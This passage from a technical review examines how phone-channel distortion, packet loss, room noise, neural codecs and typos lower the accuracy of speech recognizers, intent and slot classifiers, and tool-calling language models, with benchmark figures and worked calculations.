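- The same recording made 15 dB quieter: 40.6%
- Steady room noise: 42.7%
- A good phone connection, with a band of 200–3,500 Hz, compressed loudness, light noise and electrical hum: 49.3%
- A poor 2G call, with a band of 400–2,500 Hz, heavy noise, distortion like that of clipping, and one to three gaps of 50–200 milliseconds: 79.4%

A quiet voice did no harm when there was no noise. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 23% to 79%, but the 23% comes from a different set of recordings, so the fair comparison is between 40.6% and 79.4%.

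OmniASR-LLM-7B, a multilingual model, was the best recognizer on the studio recordings, with a WER of 31.6%, but one of the worst on simulated phone audio, with a WER of 84.3% on the good connection. A plausible reason is that its training included little audio of this kind, but Marilign and colleagues didn't test that. Their simulation also applies several distortions at once, so they can't tell how much each contributes, and it doesn't run the audio through real mobile codecs.

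Test designers sometimes apply the phone channel in every condition, so comparing the conditions does not show its effect. Ray and colleagues, for example, apply the G.711 codec at 8,000 samples a second even to their "clean" simulated calls. The difference between their clean and noisy scores therefore reflects background noise, muffling and lost audio, but not the telephone's limited frequency range.

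### Packet loss

Internet and mobile calls send speech in packets, each typically holding a frame of about 20 milliseconds. When a packet arrives too late to play, the receiver covers the gap, often by repeating or fading out the previous sound. This works for a single frame, but a gap of several frames can remove a whole consonant, so the length of the gaps matters as well as their number.

The Gilbert–Elliott model produces gaps of realistic length with two states. In the good state, packets arrive. In the bad state, the network loses them, either all of them, as in the simplest version, or a fixed share. Before each frame, the connection moves from good to bad with probability p and from bad to good with probability r. In the long run it spends this share of the time in the bad state:

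$$\pi_{\text{bad}}=\frac{p}{p+r}$$

If p = 1%, r = 49% and the network loses every frame in the bad state, the loss rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.49) = 2%. A burst continues with probability 51% after each lost frame, so its average length is 1 / 0.49 ≈ 2.04 frames, or about 41 milliseconds. About a quarter of bursts (0.51² = 26%) last three frames or more.

If losses were independent at the same 2% rate, hardly any gaps would reach three frames (0.02² = 0.04%), but more requests would have gaps. A three-second request has 150 frames. About 5% of such requests would arrive complete with independent losses (0.98¹⁵⁰), compared with about 22% with the bursts above (0.98 × 0.99¹⁴⁹), though the rest would have longer gaps. A test that drops frames independently therefore puts mostly short gaps in nearly every request, and a codec can mostly hide them.

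Ray and colleagues use milder settings for the model's bad state, in which the network drops only 20% of frames. To reach their average loss of 2%, the connection has to be in that state about 10% of the time. But each drop removes 150 milliseconds of audio, most of a syllable, which is enough to turn a spelled-out "B, A, D" into "B, D".

### WER in noisy rooms

Saini and colleagues measured how rising noise affects speech recognizers when the speaker is at a distance from the microphone. They recorded 15 people in an echo-free chamber, placed the recordings in 14 simulated furnished rooms with other sound sources, and ran 24 openly available recognizers on the resulting audio. The table summarizes the results for the 15 leading recognizers.

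| Speech | SNR | Mean WER | Best and worst recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo-free, no noise | – | 4.4% | 3.8% and 5.4% |
| Across a room | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% and 15.1% |
| Across a room | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% and 29.5% |
| Across a room | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% and 57.0% |

The recognizers' word error rates (WERs) differed by at most two percentage points on clean speech but by almost 30 at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. WER on clean speech is therefore almost no guide to which recognizer will work best in noise. Compressed versions of larger models kept up on clean speech but fell furthest behind in noise. When the talker walked around, WER rose by another one to three points.

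These rooms add echo as well as noise, so noise alone doesn't explain the rise from 4.4% to 10.1%. Thirteen of the 15 people weren't native English speakers, which affects every row. The benchmark excludes commercial services because testing them would mean sending them its secret recordings.

Commercial recognizers have the same difficulty. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recognizers in October and November 2026, nine of them services from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Zoom. The recordings came from VOiCES, a collection made by playing audiobook sentences in a room and recording them with a distant microphone. With several people talking in the background, WER ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. The highest rates partly reflect recordings for which a recognizer returned no text. Google's Gemini returned none within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 recordings,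 and its WER on the other 33 was 40.3%.

### Wrong, missing and invented words

Two transcripts with the same WER can contain very different errors. Under mild noise, a recognizer mostly confuses words that sound alike. Noise covers the weakest sounds first, and these are consonants. When it covers the end of "fifteen", for example, the word sounds close to "fifty". Mansoor and colleagues count an error as a near-miss when the wrong word has at least four letters and differs from the correct word by one or two letters, such as "request" for "requests".

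In heavier noise, words go missing from the transcript. Most of the errors that Mansoor and colleagues found in the recordings with background talk were deletions. Missing words can be harder to notice than a wrong word because the remaining text often reads as a complete sentence. For example, "Cancel the second booking, not the first" keeps its meaning without the last three words, but losing "the second booking, not" leaves "Cancel the first", which would cancel the wrong booking.

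Many voice systems have a voice activity detector, a small model that decides which parts of the audio contain speech and may discard the rest. It can mistake faint speech for silence, in which case the recognizer never receives the words. Mansoor and colleagues show this with whispering, which a user might do in a shared office. When they ran Whisper on 16 whispered messages, WER was 10.1% with all the audio kept and 51.4% with a detector that dropped supposed silence. On recordings of 107 people whispering the same passage, the figures were 11.5% and 42.9%. Another open recognizer, Qwen3-ASR, left out 32.2% of the whispered words in the 16 messages, and 5.7% after they made its detector less strict. In each case, a developer who looked only at WER would have blamed the recognizer for a fault in the detector.

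Developers use these detectors partly because recognizers also make the opposite error and output words that nobody said. In the noisiest rooms tested by Saini and colleagues, the smallest Whisper models had word error rates (WERs) of 117% and 137%, though both score below 10% on clean speech. At 137%, the transcript of an eight-word request would have about eleven errors. Most of the errors in the tests were insertions, with the models repeating phrases or producing whole sentences during stretches of only noise or very faint speech.

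Whisper's design makes this possible. It writes its transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. When the audio carries little information, the model relies mainly on the text and continues it with whatever usually comes next. Recognizers that tie each piece of output more closely to a moment in the audio have less freedom to do this. In tests by Saini and colleagues, well-trained models of this type (transducers) got worse more gradually, but so did large speech LLMs, which write piece by piece as Whisper does. Size and training evidently matter along with design.

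For a dialog system, an invented sentence may be worse than an empty transcript. An agent can respond to an empty transcript by asking the user to repeat the request, but a fluent invented sentence may look like a new request and lead to a wrong action. A detector that rejects all doubtful audio reduces this risk but loses quiet speech, and how much it loses depends on its setting. The relaxed setting for Qwen3-ASR recovered most of the whispered words without producing text on silent recordings.

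### Audio tokens in speech LLMs

The encoder of a speech LLM produces either vectors or discrete units called audio tokens. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that vectors preserve finer nuances of the voice, while compression into tokens can discard acoustic cues. As with the pieces of text in the previous section, a small change in the input can replace one audio token with another.

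Many discrete tokens come from a neural audio codec, a trained network that compresses sound and reconstructs it. An encoder turns each short frame of audio into a vector. The codec replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, then finds the nearest entry in a second codebook for the part left over, and so on. The numbers of the chosen entries are the tokens. With f frames a second, k codebooks and C entries in each, the bitrate is at most

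$$R=f\,k\log_2 C$$

A codec with 75 frames a second and eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, each identified by 10 bits, uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, less than a tenth of what G.711 uses. Those few bits have to encode the noise as well as the speech. Noise from a fan shifts the vector for an "s", and if the vector ends up nearer to another codebook entry, the language model receives a different token.

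Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, added everyday noise, white noise and echo to clean speech, passed it through five neural codecs, and transcribed the reconstructed audio with Whisper. DAC preserved the words best at its highest bitrate, though even it made heavily noisy speech harder to recognize. SpeechTokenizer, which was designed mainly for spoken language models, was one of the two codecs most sensitive to noise. DAC's advantage did not hold at 3,000 bits per second, where EnCodec did better in most conditions.

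Tseng and Harwath offer a partial explanation. For an ideal codec f, the output for speech X mixed with noise Y would equal the sum of the outputs for each alone, f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y). Neural codecs depart from this ideal, especially at low bitrates, and so create distortions that neither sound would have produced alone. DAC came closest to the ideal, but with just five codecs, the pattern is only suggestive. All five also weakened frequencies above 2,000 Hz, the consonant range that phone lines also partly remove.

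Neural codecs can make speech recognition less accurate even when no noise is added. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026), Whisper's large model had a WER of 17.3% on conversations in African-accented speech, and 28% to 30% after the audio passed through DAC or LanguageCodec at medium to high bitrates. With FocalCodec and the low-bitrate settings of WavTokenizer, WER was between 35% and 57%. However, *FocalCodec* (2025), the paper that introduced that codec, reports that it added fewer word errors than competing codecs on two sets of noisy recordings. FocalCodec was trained only on English speech, and unfamiliar accents may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, as may the choice of recordings.

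These experiments measure the codec indirectly, by turning the tokens back into sound and transcribing it with a speech recognizer. A speech LLM uses the tokens directly, so it may lose more or less than the recognizer does. *FocalCodec* avoided Whisper's large model in its tests because that model corrects faulty pronunciation and tolerates noise, so a rise from 17% to 28% with that model may understate how much of the speech the codec lost.

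## How typed noise lowers intent, slot and tool-call accuracy

Typing errors lower accuracy by about one point in some dialog systems and about thirty in others. Part of that range arises because tests measure different things, since a system can identify the intent of a misspelled request and still miss the destination city. The rest depends on how many errors a test contains and which words they affect.

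### Paired tests and ways to state the loss

Researchers isolate the effect of noise with a paired test. They make a noisy copy of each request, keep the correct answer unchanged and run the system on both versions. Pairing is especially useful when a kind of noise suits only some requests. For example, annotators working for Sengupta and colleagues found a natural abbreviation for only 99 of the roughly 200 airline requests they tried. For a fair comparison, results on the abbreviated requests should be set against results on the clean versions of those 99, not on all 893 requests in the test set.

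Pairs also make the result more precise. Suppose that typos break b of the n requests that the system got right in clean form, and that they happen to repair c requests that it got wrong. The drop in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 199 requests, b = 22 and c = 4, the drop is 9.0 points, plus or minus 4.9 at 95% confidence. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, with accuracies near 71% and 62%, would widen the margin to about 9.2 points, too wide to rule out that typos had no effect.

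The same loss can look large or small depending on how a paper reports it. The table compares three results discussed below. The first two rows are for a BERT-based classifier tested on airline requests. The third is for OpenAI's o4-mini making tool calls, where typos caused 18 more failures in 199 requests.

| Score | Clean | With typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
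| Intent accuracy | 98.8% | 97.3% | 1.5 points | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| Slot F1 | 95.6 | 86.5 | 9.1 points | 9.5% | 3.1 |
| Tool-call accuracy | 70.9% | 61.8% | 9.0 points | 12.8% | 1.3 |

The absolute drop is the best guide to how many more users will have a problem. The last column matters to a developer whose system was nearly perfect on clean input, because a drop of 1.5 points more than doubled the number of wrong intents. Neither measure compares strong and weak systems fairly, since a system that gets little right on clean input has little accuracy to lose.

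Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a fairer comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on altered ones too, so they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on altered images from accuracy on ordinary ones, using models with no special training for robustness. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that prediction:

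$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{noisy}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A model with ρ = 0 is only as robust to noise as its general quality would suggest. In tests of 204 image classifiers, Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial corruptions often didn't carry over to natural changes in the images. If the same is true of text, a good score on random letter swaps is weak evidence that a model is robust to human typos.

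### Misspellings and capitals in 2021

Sengupta and colleagues' 2021 test suite covers seven kinds of altered input. It uses two standard datasets, ATIS (airline requests) and SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant, such as to play a song). The table gives the scores of their BERT classifier, trained only on clean requests.

| Change to the request | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
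|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| All capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Altered word forms | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Average of the changes | 86.6 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 78.7 |

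The two datasets have almost the same average intent accuracy, but for different reasons. On SNIPS, capitals cause almost all of the loss, and accuracy under the other five changes averages 98.3%, the same as on clean requests. On ATIS, synonyms, paraphrases and abbreviations also lower accuracy substantially. Converting every request to lower case would therefore probably fix the intent problem on SNIPS but only part of it on ATIS.

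The first row averages the clean versions from all the pairs, so it is not an exact baseline for any single change. For misspellings, Sengupta and colleagues also report a direct comparison. On ATIS, intent accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.3% and slot F1 from 95.6 to 86.5. On SNIPS, intent accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.7% and slot F1 from 96.3 to 91.2. In their discussion, they report the largest loss of intent accuracy as 0.2 points, but the loss on ATIS was 1.5 points, or about 13 of the 893 requests.

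Intents survive misspellings because requests are redundant. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", the words "book", "flight" and "from" all point to the same intent. If a user misspells each word independently with probability 15%, the rate in this test, the chance of misspelling all three is 0.15³ ≈ 0.3%. A slot value usually lacks this redundancy. The chance of misspelling at least one word of "San Jose" is 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. Context still suggests that the misspelled words name a city, but the model has to recognize where the name begins and ends.

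The calculation probably overstates the damage to slot values in this test, because most of the misspellings were in the surrounding words. The slot loss on ATIS was still about six times the intent loss. The classifier also failed more often on "nite" for "night" than on "suntday" for "sunday", perhaps because "suntday" still contains recognizable parts of the original word.

All-capital input removes the redundancy because it changes every word. Sengupta and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters. Its vocabulary contains few all-capital words, so the tokenizer breaks "WOULD" into W, O, U and LD. In a typical SNIPS request of about nine words, seven or eight reach the model intact at a misspelling rate of 15%, but hardly any do when the input is all capitals. Intent accuracy on all-capital input was 23.3%, not far above the 14% expected from choosing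 randomly among the seven intents.

The ATIS intent score of 72.2%, though much higher, may be no more useful, because about 70% of ATIS test requests ask for flights and a system that always answered "flight" would score nearly as well. The slot F1 of 22.7 is more informative because it shows that the classifier could no longer extract most of the details needed for a booking.

Redundancy also doesn't help when a model has learned to depend on a single word. In the ATIS training data, "flight" is associated with requests for flights and "plane" with questions about types of aircraft. When a user asks for a "plane" to Boston, the classifier often labels the request as a question about aircraft. This explains how synonyms could lower intent accuracy on ATIS by almost 20 points while misspellings hardly lowered it. ATIS requests have about half as many distinct words outside the slot values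 as SNIPS requests, so the classifier had more opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

### When errors hit the slot values

Other tests from the same period found much larger losses from typos. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Noise-SF, a set of requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. Crowd workers wrote the noisy versions, and annotators marked the slots. The two models trained on about 61,000 clean requests. One used BERT, and the other used an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word.

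| Noise-SF test set | LSTM slot F1 | BERT slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Typos | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| Speech recognition errors | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Extra words | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Shortened requests | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| Paraphrases | 88.1 | 90.4 |

BERT lost 28.6 points to typos, three times the loss that Sengupta and colleagues measured on ATIS. The average loss over all five changes was 13.6 points, again far below the largest loss. Although BERT was pretrained on far more text than the LSTM, it lost only three points less to typos.

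Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the models identifying slots by relying heavily on the letters or word pieces of the value itself, such as "Cambridge", and less on the surrounding words. Typos often damage the name, while paraphrases leave it intact and change the context. The data may differ as well as the models. According to Noise-SF, its typos often come from nonstandard abbreviations, which can change a word more than one wrong key does.

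Results from the testing toolkit LAUG are further evidence that where the damage occurs matters more than how much there is. In 2020, Liu and colleagues used LAUG to alter requests from MultiWOZ, a large collection of travel conversations, and measured F1 over the complete interpretation, including intents and slot values. LAUG's word test swaps, deletes, inserts and replaces whole words, but doesn't misspell them. These operations leave slot values alone, though the test separately exchanges some values for other valid ones and updates the labels.

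| Change | Characters changed | BERT F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.4 | – |
| Altered words | 17.9% | 91.0 | 2.4 |
| Paraphrases | 60.3% | 88.5 | 4.9 |
| Speech disfluencies | 22.7% | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Simulated recognition errors | 7.9% | 82.4 | 11.1 |

Speech recognition errors changed the fewest characters but lowered accuracy the most. They often changed slot values, such as by turning "13:45" into "thirteen forty five", a form that was rare in BERT's training data. The loss would probably have been larger if LAUG had kept the traveler's intended value as the label whenever that value was misrecognized. Most of the loss from disfluencies came from corrections like "King's College, sorry, I mean Cambridge", where the rejected value is also a valid slot value.

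Models that generate the interpretation as text lost more points in the word test than models that label the input. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, lost 6.2 points and a generator called CopyNet lost 5.7, compared with 2.4 for BERT. A generating model can omit a city named in the request or replace it with another, while a labeling model can't output a city that isn't in the request. The comparison covers only five models from 2020 or earlier, and they differ in size and training as well as design.

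Slot accuracy also falls further when typos are combined with other changes. In a separate experiment on SNIPS, the LSTM had a slot F1 of 93.9 on clean requests, 55.7 with typos, 80.8 with synonyms and 71.2 with irrelevant text added. With all three changes together it scored 33.0, slightly below the 36.3 expected if each change removed a fixed share of the remaining score. Testing one kind of noise at a time can therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy on a request that is misspelled, oddly worded and full of irrelevant detail.

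Even a moderate fall in slot F1 can be serious for a booking, which requires every value to be right. If F1 roughly equals the chance that any one value is correct, and errors are independent, BERT's 9-point drop on ATIS, from 95.6 to 86.5, would cut the share of two-slot requests with both values right from about 91% (0.956²) to 75% (0.865²).

### Typos in requests to language models

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including typos, so results for BERT may not apply to them. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used their typo generator MulTypo to test 18 open models on several tasks in several languages. Typos did the least harm in natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They did more harm in tasks that involve reasoning or writing longer answers, such as math problems and translation. After training to follow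 instructions, models performed better on clean text, but some became more sensitive to typos.

The difference between tasks resembles the one between intents and slots. A classifier can often choose among a few labels from the general sense of a sentence, but a math problem may depend on a single word like "each" or "remaining". MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, so the models made these mistakes even though every number in the problem was correct. Tool calls are probably more like math problems than natural language inference, because one wrong argument makes the whole call wrong.

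AgentRobustBench tests tool calls directly. Zhou and colleagues took 199 requests from five existing benchmarks and altered them, the available tools or the tools' responses in 22 ways. They tested 21 models, of which 20 were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and one was o4-mini. The average results seem reassuring about user input:

- Changes to the wording of requests and tool descriptions cost every model less than 5 points.
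- Duplicate or similar tools cost most models 10 to 20 points.
- Errors returned by the first tool call, such as a timeout, cost about 30 points.
- Misleading tool names, prices or response times cost about 40 points.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mostly absorb the first kind of change. But it comprises four separate changes, and only two of them affect what the user types. Their detailed results give these averages over the 21 models:

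| Change | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 points | 3.0 and 13.1 |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 points | −1.0 and 8.5 |
| Paraphrased tool description | 0.3 points | −1.5 and 4.5 |
| Paraphrased parameter description | 0.7 points | −1.5 and 5.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, on average by more than three times as much as paraphrasing did. The figure of under 5 points averages the effect of typos with that of two changes that had almost no effect. Most models' individual results are uncertain, with margins of about 9 points, and only five models' margins clearly exclude zero. The margins are about as wide as they would be if the samples were treated as unrelated, so a paired analysis would probably give clearer results. The drop across all 21 models is stronger evidence than any single result, although the models all received the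 same 199 requests and their errors are not independent.

The average for misleading tool information also combines very different results. Four of the six versions lowered o4-mini's score by between 10 and 16 points, but the two that abbreviated the correct tool's name lowered it by about 60. In one of these, the correct tool was `mut_type.find`, and a wrong tool had the clearer name `mutation_type.find`. A person might choose the wrong one too. These faults are also in the developer's list of tools, so the developer can correct them before anyone uses the system, whereas typos come in users' requests.

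The typo test is easier than real typing in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini to add two to four typos to each request but leave numbers, dates, proper nouns and technical terms unchanged. In a question about a gene mutation, it misspelled "the" and "mutation" but kept the identification number needed for the tool call. Another model checked 50 pairs and rated the intent as broken in none of them. However, gpt-4o-mini didn't always follow its instructions, and one request misspelled the names of a patient and a doctor as "Jonh" and "Smmith".

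Misspelled arguments probably cause many of the failures. In one altered request, the user asks for a "Lndscape Architect" in Portland. An agent can choose the right tool and city and still fail if it copies "Lndscape" into the profession argument. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of copying error. Correcting the word would usually be right, but an agent that corrects every unfamiliar word will eventually change a real surname or product code.

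The test is harsher than real use in other respects. It gives the agent only one turn, so an agent that asks "Did you mean John?" instead of calling a tool gets no credit, though a user might prefer that question to a wrong appointment. Each test request also contains at least two typos, while many real requests have none. If 13% of requests contained typos, as in Walmart's product searches, an average drop of 7.7 points on those requests would lower overall accuracy by about 1 point. If 50% did, which is the rate a 2% error rate per character implies for short flight requests, overall accuracy would fall by about 4 points.

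### Has scale solved typos?

Larger models give more correct answers to misspelled requests. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, accuracy with typos was 58.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 65.3% for the one with 32 billion.

But the larger models were also better on clean requests, and the gap between clean and misspelled requests didn't consistently shrink with size:

| Model family | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
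|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.5 points | 10.6 points | 10.1 points |
| MUA-RL | 7.5 points | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |
| LoopTool | 13.1 points | – | 10.6 points |

Only LoopTool improved, by 2.5 points, which is well within the margin of error. The largest of the three Qwen3 models scored 65.3% on misspelled requests, slightly below the smallest one's 67.3% on clean requests. The smallest loss was 3.0 points, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had the lowest clean accuracy (51.8%) and therefore the least accuracy to lose.

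Effective robustness allows for such differences. A straight line fitted to the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues didn't train on altered requests gives

$$A_{\text{typos}}\approx 13\%+0.69\times A_{\text{clean}}$$

The line predicts 61.6% for o4-mini and 64.7% for the largest Qwen3 model, both within a point of the actual scores. Of the 19 models, LoopTool with 8 billion parameters is furthest from the line, at 3.7 points below it. Of the two models that were trained on altered requests, one is 3.2 points above the line and the other is 0.8 points below. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so none of these differences shows that a model is especially resistant to typos.

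Along the line, each additional point of accuracy on clean requests came with only about 0.7 points on misspelled ones. Chance differences in the clean scores tend to make such a slope too shallow, so the true figure may be closer to 1. The results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that making models larger has solved the problem of typos, at least up to 32 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, which the test doesn't include. Its only closed model, o4-mini, dates from April 2025.

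Unlike the early classifiers, language models can interpret "teh" or "mutaiton" without first being trained on a particular set of requests. They still have trouble with details that a tool call must reproduce exactly. Training on altered data can reduce the losses in accuracy, but someone who searches for harmful misspellings can make them much larger.

### Confidence scores under noise

A dialog system could avoid many wrong actions if its confidence fell whenever noise made it likely to be wrong. A classifier typically computes a score z<sub>k</sub> for each label k and turns the scores into probabilities:

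$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system usually treats the highest probability as its confidence. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The probabilities only compare the labels with one another, so they don't measure how familiar the input is. An unfamiliar sequence of word pieces can give one label a much higher score than the rest for no good reason.

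Evidence from other machine-learning tasks suggests that a model's confidence doesn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty and found that, with every method, both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates got worse as inputs moved further from the training data. Adjusting a model's confidence on clean data didn't reliably keep it calibrated on altered data. Much of this evidence comes from distorted images, so it suggests that typos may cause similar problems but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

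Poor calibration matters because many systems use a confidence threshold to decide whether to act or ask the user. Suppose a system asks for confirmation whenever its confidence is below 90%. Of 1,000 clean slot values, 950 pass the threshold and 19 of those (2%) are wrong. With typos, confidence falls somewhat and only 850 pass, but 68 of those (8%) are wrong. The system now asks for confirmation 150 times instead of 50, yet accepts more than three times as many wrong values.

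Some errors will pass any confidence threshold. A well-calibrated system should be confident about a request for LAS even when the user meant LAX. An agent may assign a high probability to each letter of a misspelled name because copying is easy, even though no customer has that name. Searching the customer database would reveal that mistake more reliably than checking the model's confidence.

Developers can check their confidence thresholds by comparing a system's confidence and accuracy on the same requests with and without typos. If typos lower average confidence from 97% to 94% but accuracy from 96% to 87%, overconfidence has grown from 1 point to 7, and a threshold chosen on clean requests will let through more errors than the developer intended.

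## How speech noise leads to wrong actions and failed tasks

A recognition error does harm only if it changes what the system does. That depends mostly on which word is wrong and, in a long call, on whether anyone notices the mistake before the system acts on it.

### One wrong word in a tool call

Wang and colleagues ran 594 spoken requests through three recognizers and passed each transcript to the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The right response was a tool call for 540 of the requests and no call for the other 54. An action counted as correct only if both the function and the arguments matched the reference.

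| Transcript | WER | Right function | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True wording | – | 91.3% | 82.3% |
| Whisper (large) | 6.3% | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice | 7.2% | 86.1% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer | 8.1% | 85.2% | 71.9% |

Whisper got about one word in sixteen wrong, which lowered the score by 7.4 points, or 44 actions. In about half of these failures, the model no longer chose the right function. In the rest, it chose the right function but gave it a wrong argument.

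WER ranked the three recognizers correctly, so it can be useful for comparing recognizers that make a similar mix of errors. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a particular transcript will cause a wrong action. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed one word in the true transcripts of 210 of the requests, choosing a different type of word for each version, so that every version of a request had the same number of errors. The table gives the results for Qwen and, in the last column, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

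| Word changed | Correct actions broken | Wrong actions repaired | Net loss (Qwen) | Net loss (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points | 23.3 points |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points | 15.7 points |
| Word that sets the intent | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Other slot value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points | 8.6 points |
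| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Any other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |

Changing a negation did about nine times as much damage as changing a function word, though both add the same amount to WER. The order of the top two rows is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap, with negations at 20.0 to 31.9 points and numbers at 16.7 to 27.6.

Only 51 of the 210 number edits broke a correct action, which is surprisingly few because a wrong number should almost always make the call wrong. Perhaps many of the edits resembled "two" misheard as "too", which a model can correct from context. The 210 requests are also unusual because each had to allow an edit of every type, so the percentages are a weak guide to real traffic. The contrast between words that matter to the call and words that don't is more reliable.

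In nearly half of the 216 broken actions, the agent called the right function with a wrong value. These failures are awkward for developers because the call usually runs without an error message. Another 22% had missing or badly formed arguments, and 19% used the wrong function.

The recognizers' own errors had a different mix. Of the transcripts with a wrong negation, 48% led to a failed action, compared with 34% for numbers, 29% for names and 9% for function words. But wrong negations were rare, appearing in only 42 transcripts, while 104 had a wrong number and 128 had a wrong name. Names and numbers were therefore involved in more failures than negations (72 compared with 20, although a transcript with several errors counts more than once). A developer who can improve recognition of only one type of word should probably choose names or numbers.

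Wang and colleagues also tested whether knowing the type of word affected by an error improves predictions based on simpler measures. They trained a classifier to predict which edits would break a correct action and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful edit above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.62 using only the extent and kind of the edit, the length of the request and the benchmark it came from. Adding two measures of how far the edit changed the meaning raised this to 0.70, adding a flag for words that matter to the call raised it to 0.73, and adding the exact type of word raised it to 0.78. The classifier needs the true transcript, so it can help a developer compare recognizers but can't catch errors in live use.

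The requests were all in English and spoken by a synthesizer, and both language models were small and dated from 2024. Larger models may use context better, but some wrong values will remain impossible to correct.

### When WER misjudges the damage

Clinicians' judgments of transcripts reveal a similar weakness in WER. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare 298 statements by patients with their automatic transcripts. The statements came from 21 calls that a language-model agent made to patients after cataract surgery and 21 mock consultations in general practice. For each one, the clinicians decided whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER correlated only weakly with their ratings, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.21. (A value of 0 means no association between two rankings, and 1 means they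 agree completely.)

In one consultation, a doctor asked a patient who was short of breath about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's answer began "Not throat", which the recognizer turned into "not so". The WER for the whole answer was only 12%, but the clinicians rated the error as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a dangerous symptom. Another patient denied nausea by saying "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". That answer had a WER of 33%, but the clinicians judged that the errors made no difference.

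The correlation of 0.21 would probably be higher in a random sample of statements. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some with many errors, so the figure reflects how well WER ranks faulty transcripts. The two clinicians also initially disagreed on 21% of the cases, so even a very good automatic measure could not have matched every rating. Of the 28 measures Ellis and colleagues tried, the best was a small model that tests whether the true and transcribed versions imply each other. Its correlation was 0.42, twice that of WER but still modest.

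Some tasks tolerate many more transcription errors than tool calls do. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, turned transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into synthetic speech, then added echo and office noise at five levels. They transcribed the noisy audio with a small version of Whisper and gave the new transcripts to four language models. Meeting summaries typically didn't get worse by a statistically significant amount until WER reached about 20%, although the threshold ranged from 7% to 30%. Wang and colleagues found a loss of 7 points in tool calls at a WER of only 6%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and recordings. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people in a meeting repeat the important points, while a user usually gives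 a date only once.

Shapira and colleagues then repaired one type of word at a time in the faulty transcripts. They scored each repair by dividing the relative improvement in the task score by the square root of the reduction in WER, so repairs that helped a lot by changing few words scored higher. For GPT-4o-mini answering questions, repairing names scored 0.31, nouns in general 0.21, verbs 0.09 and adverbs 0.07. Repairing all content words in the worst transcripts cut their WER from about 90% to 40%. Summaries of these repaired transcripts were much better than summaries of transcripts that also had a WER of 40% but different types of errors.

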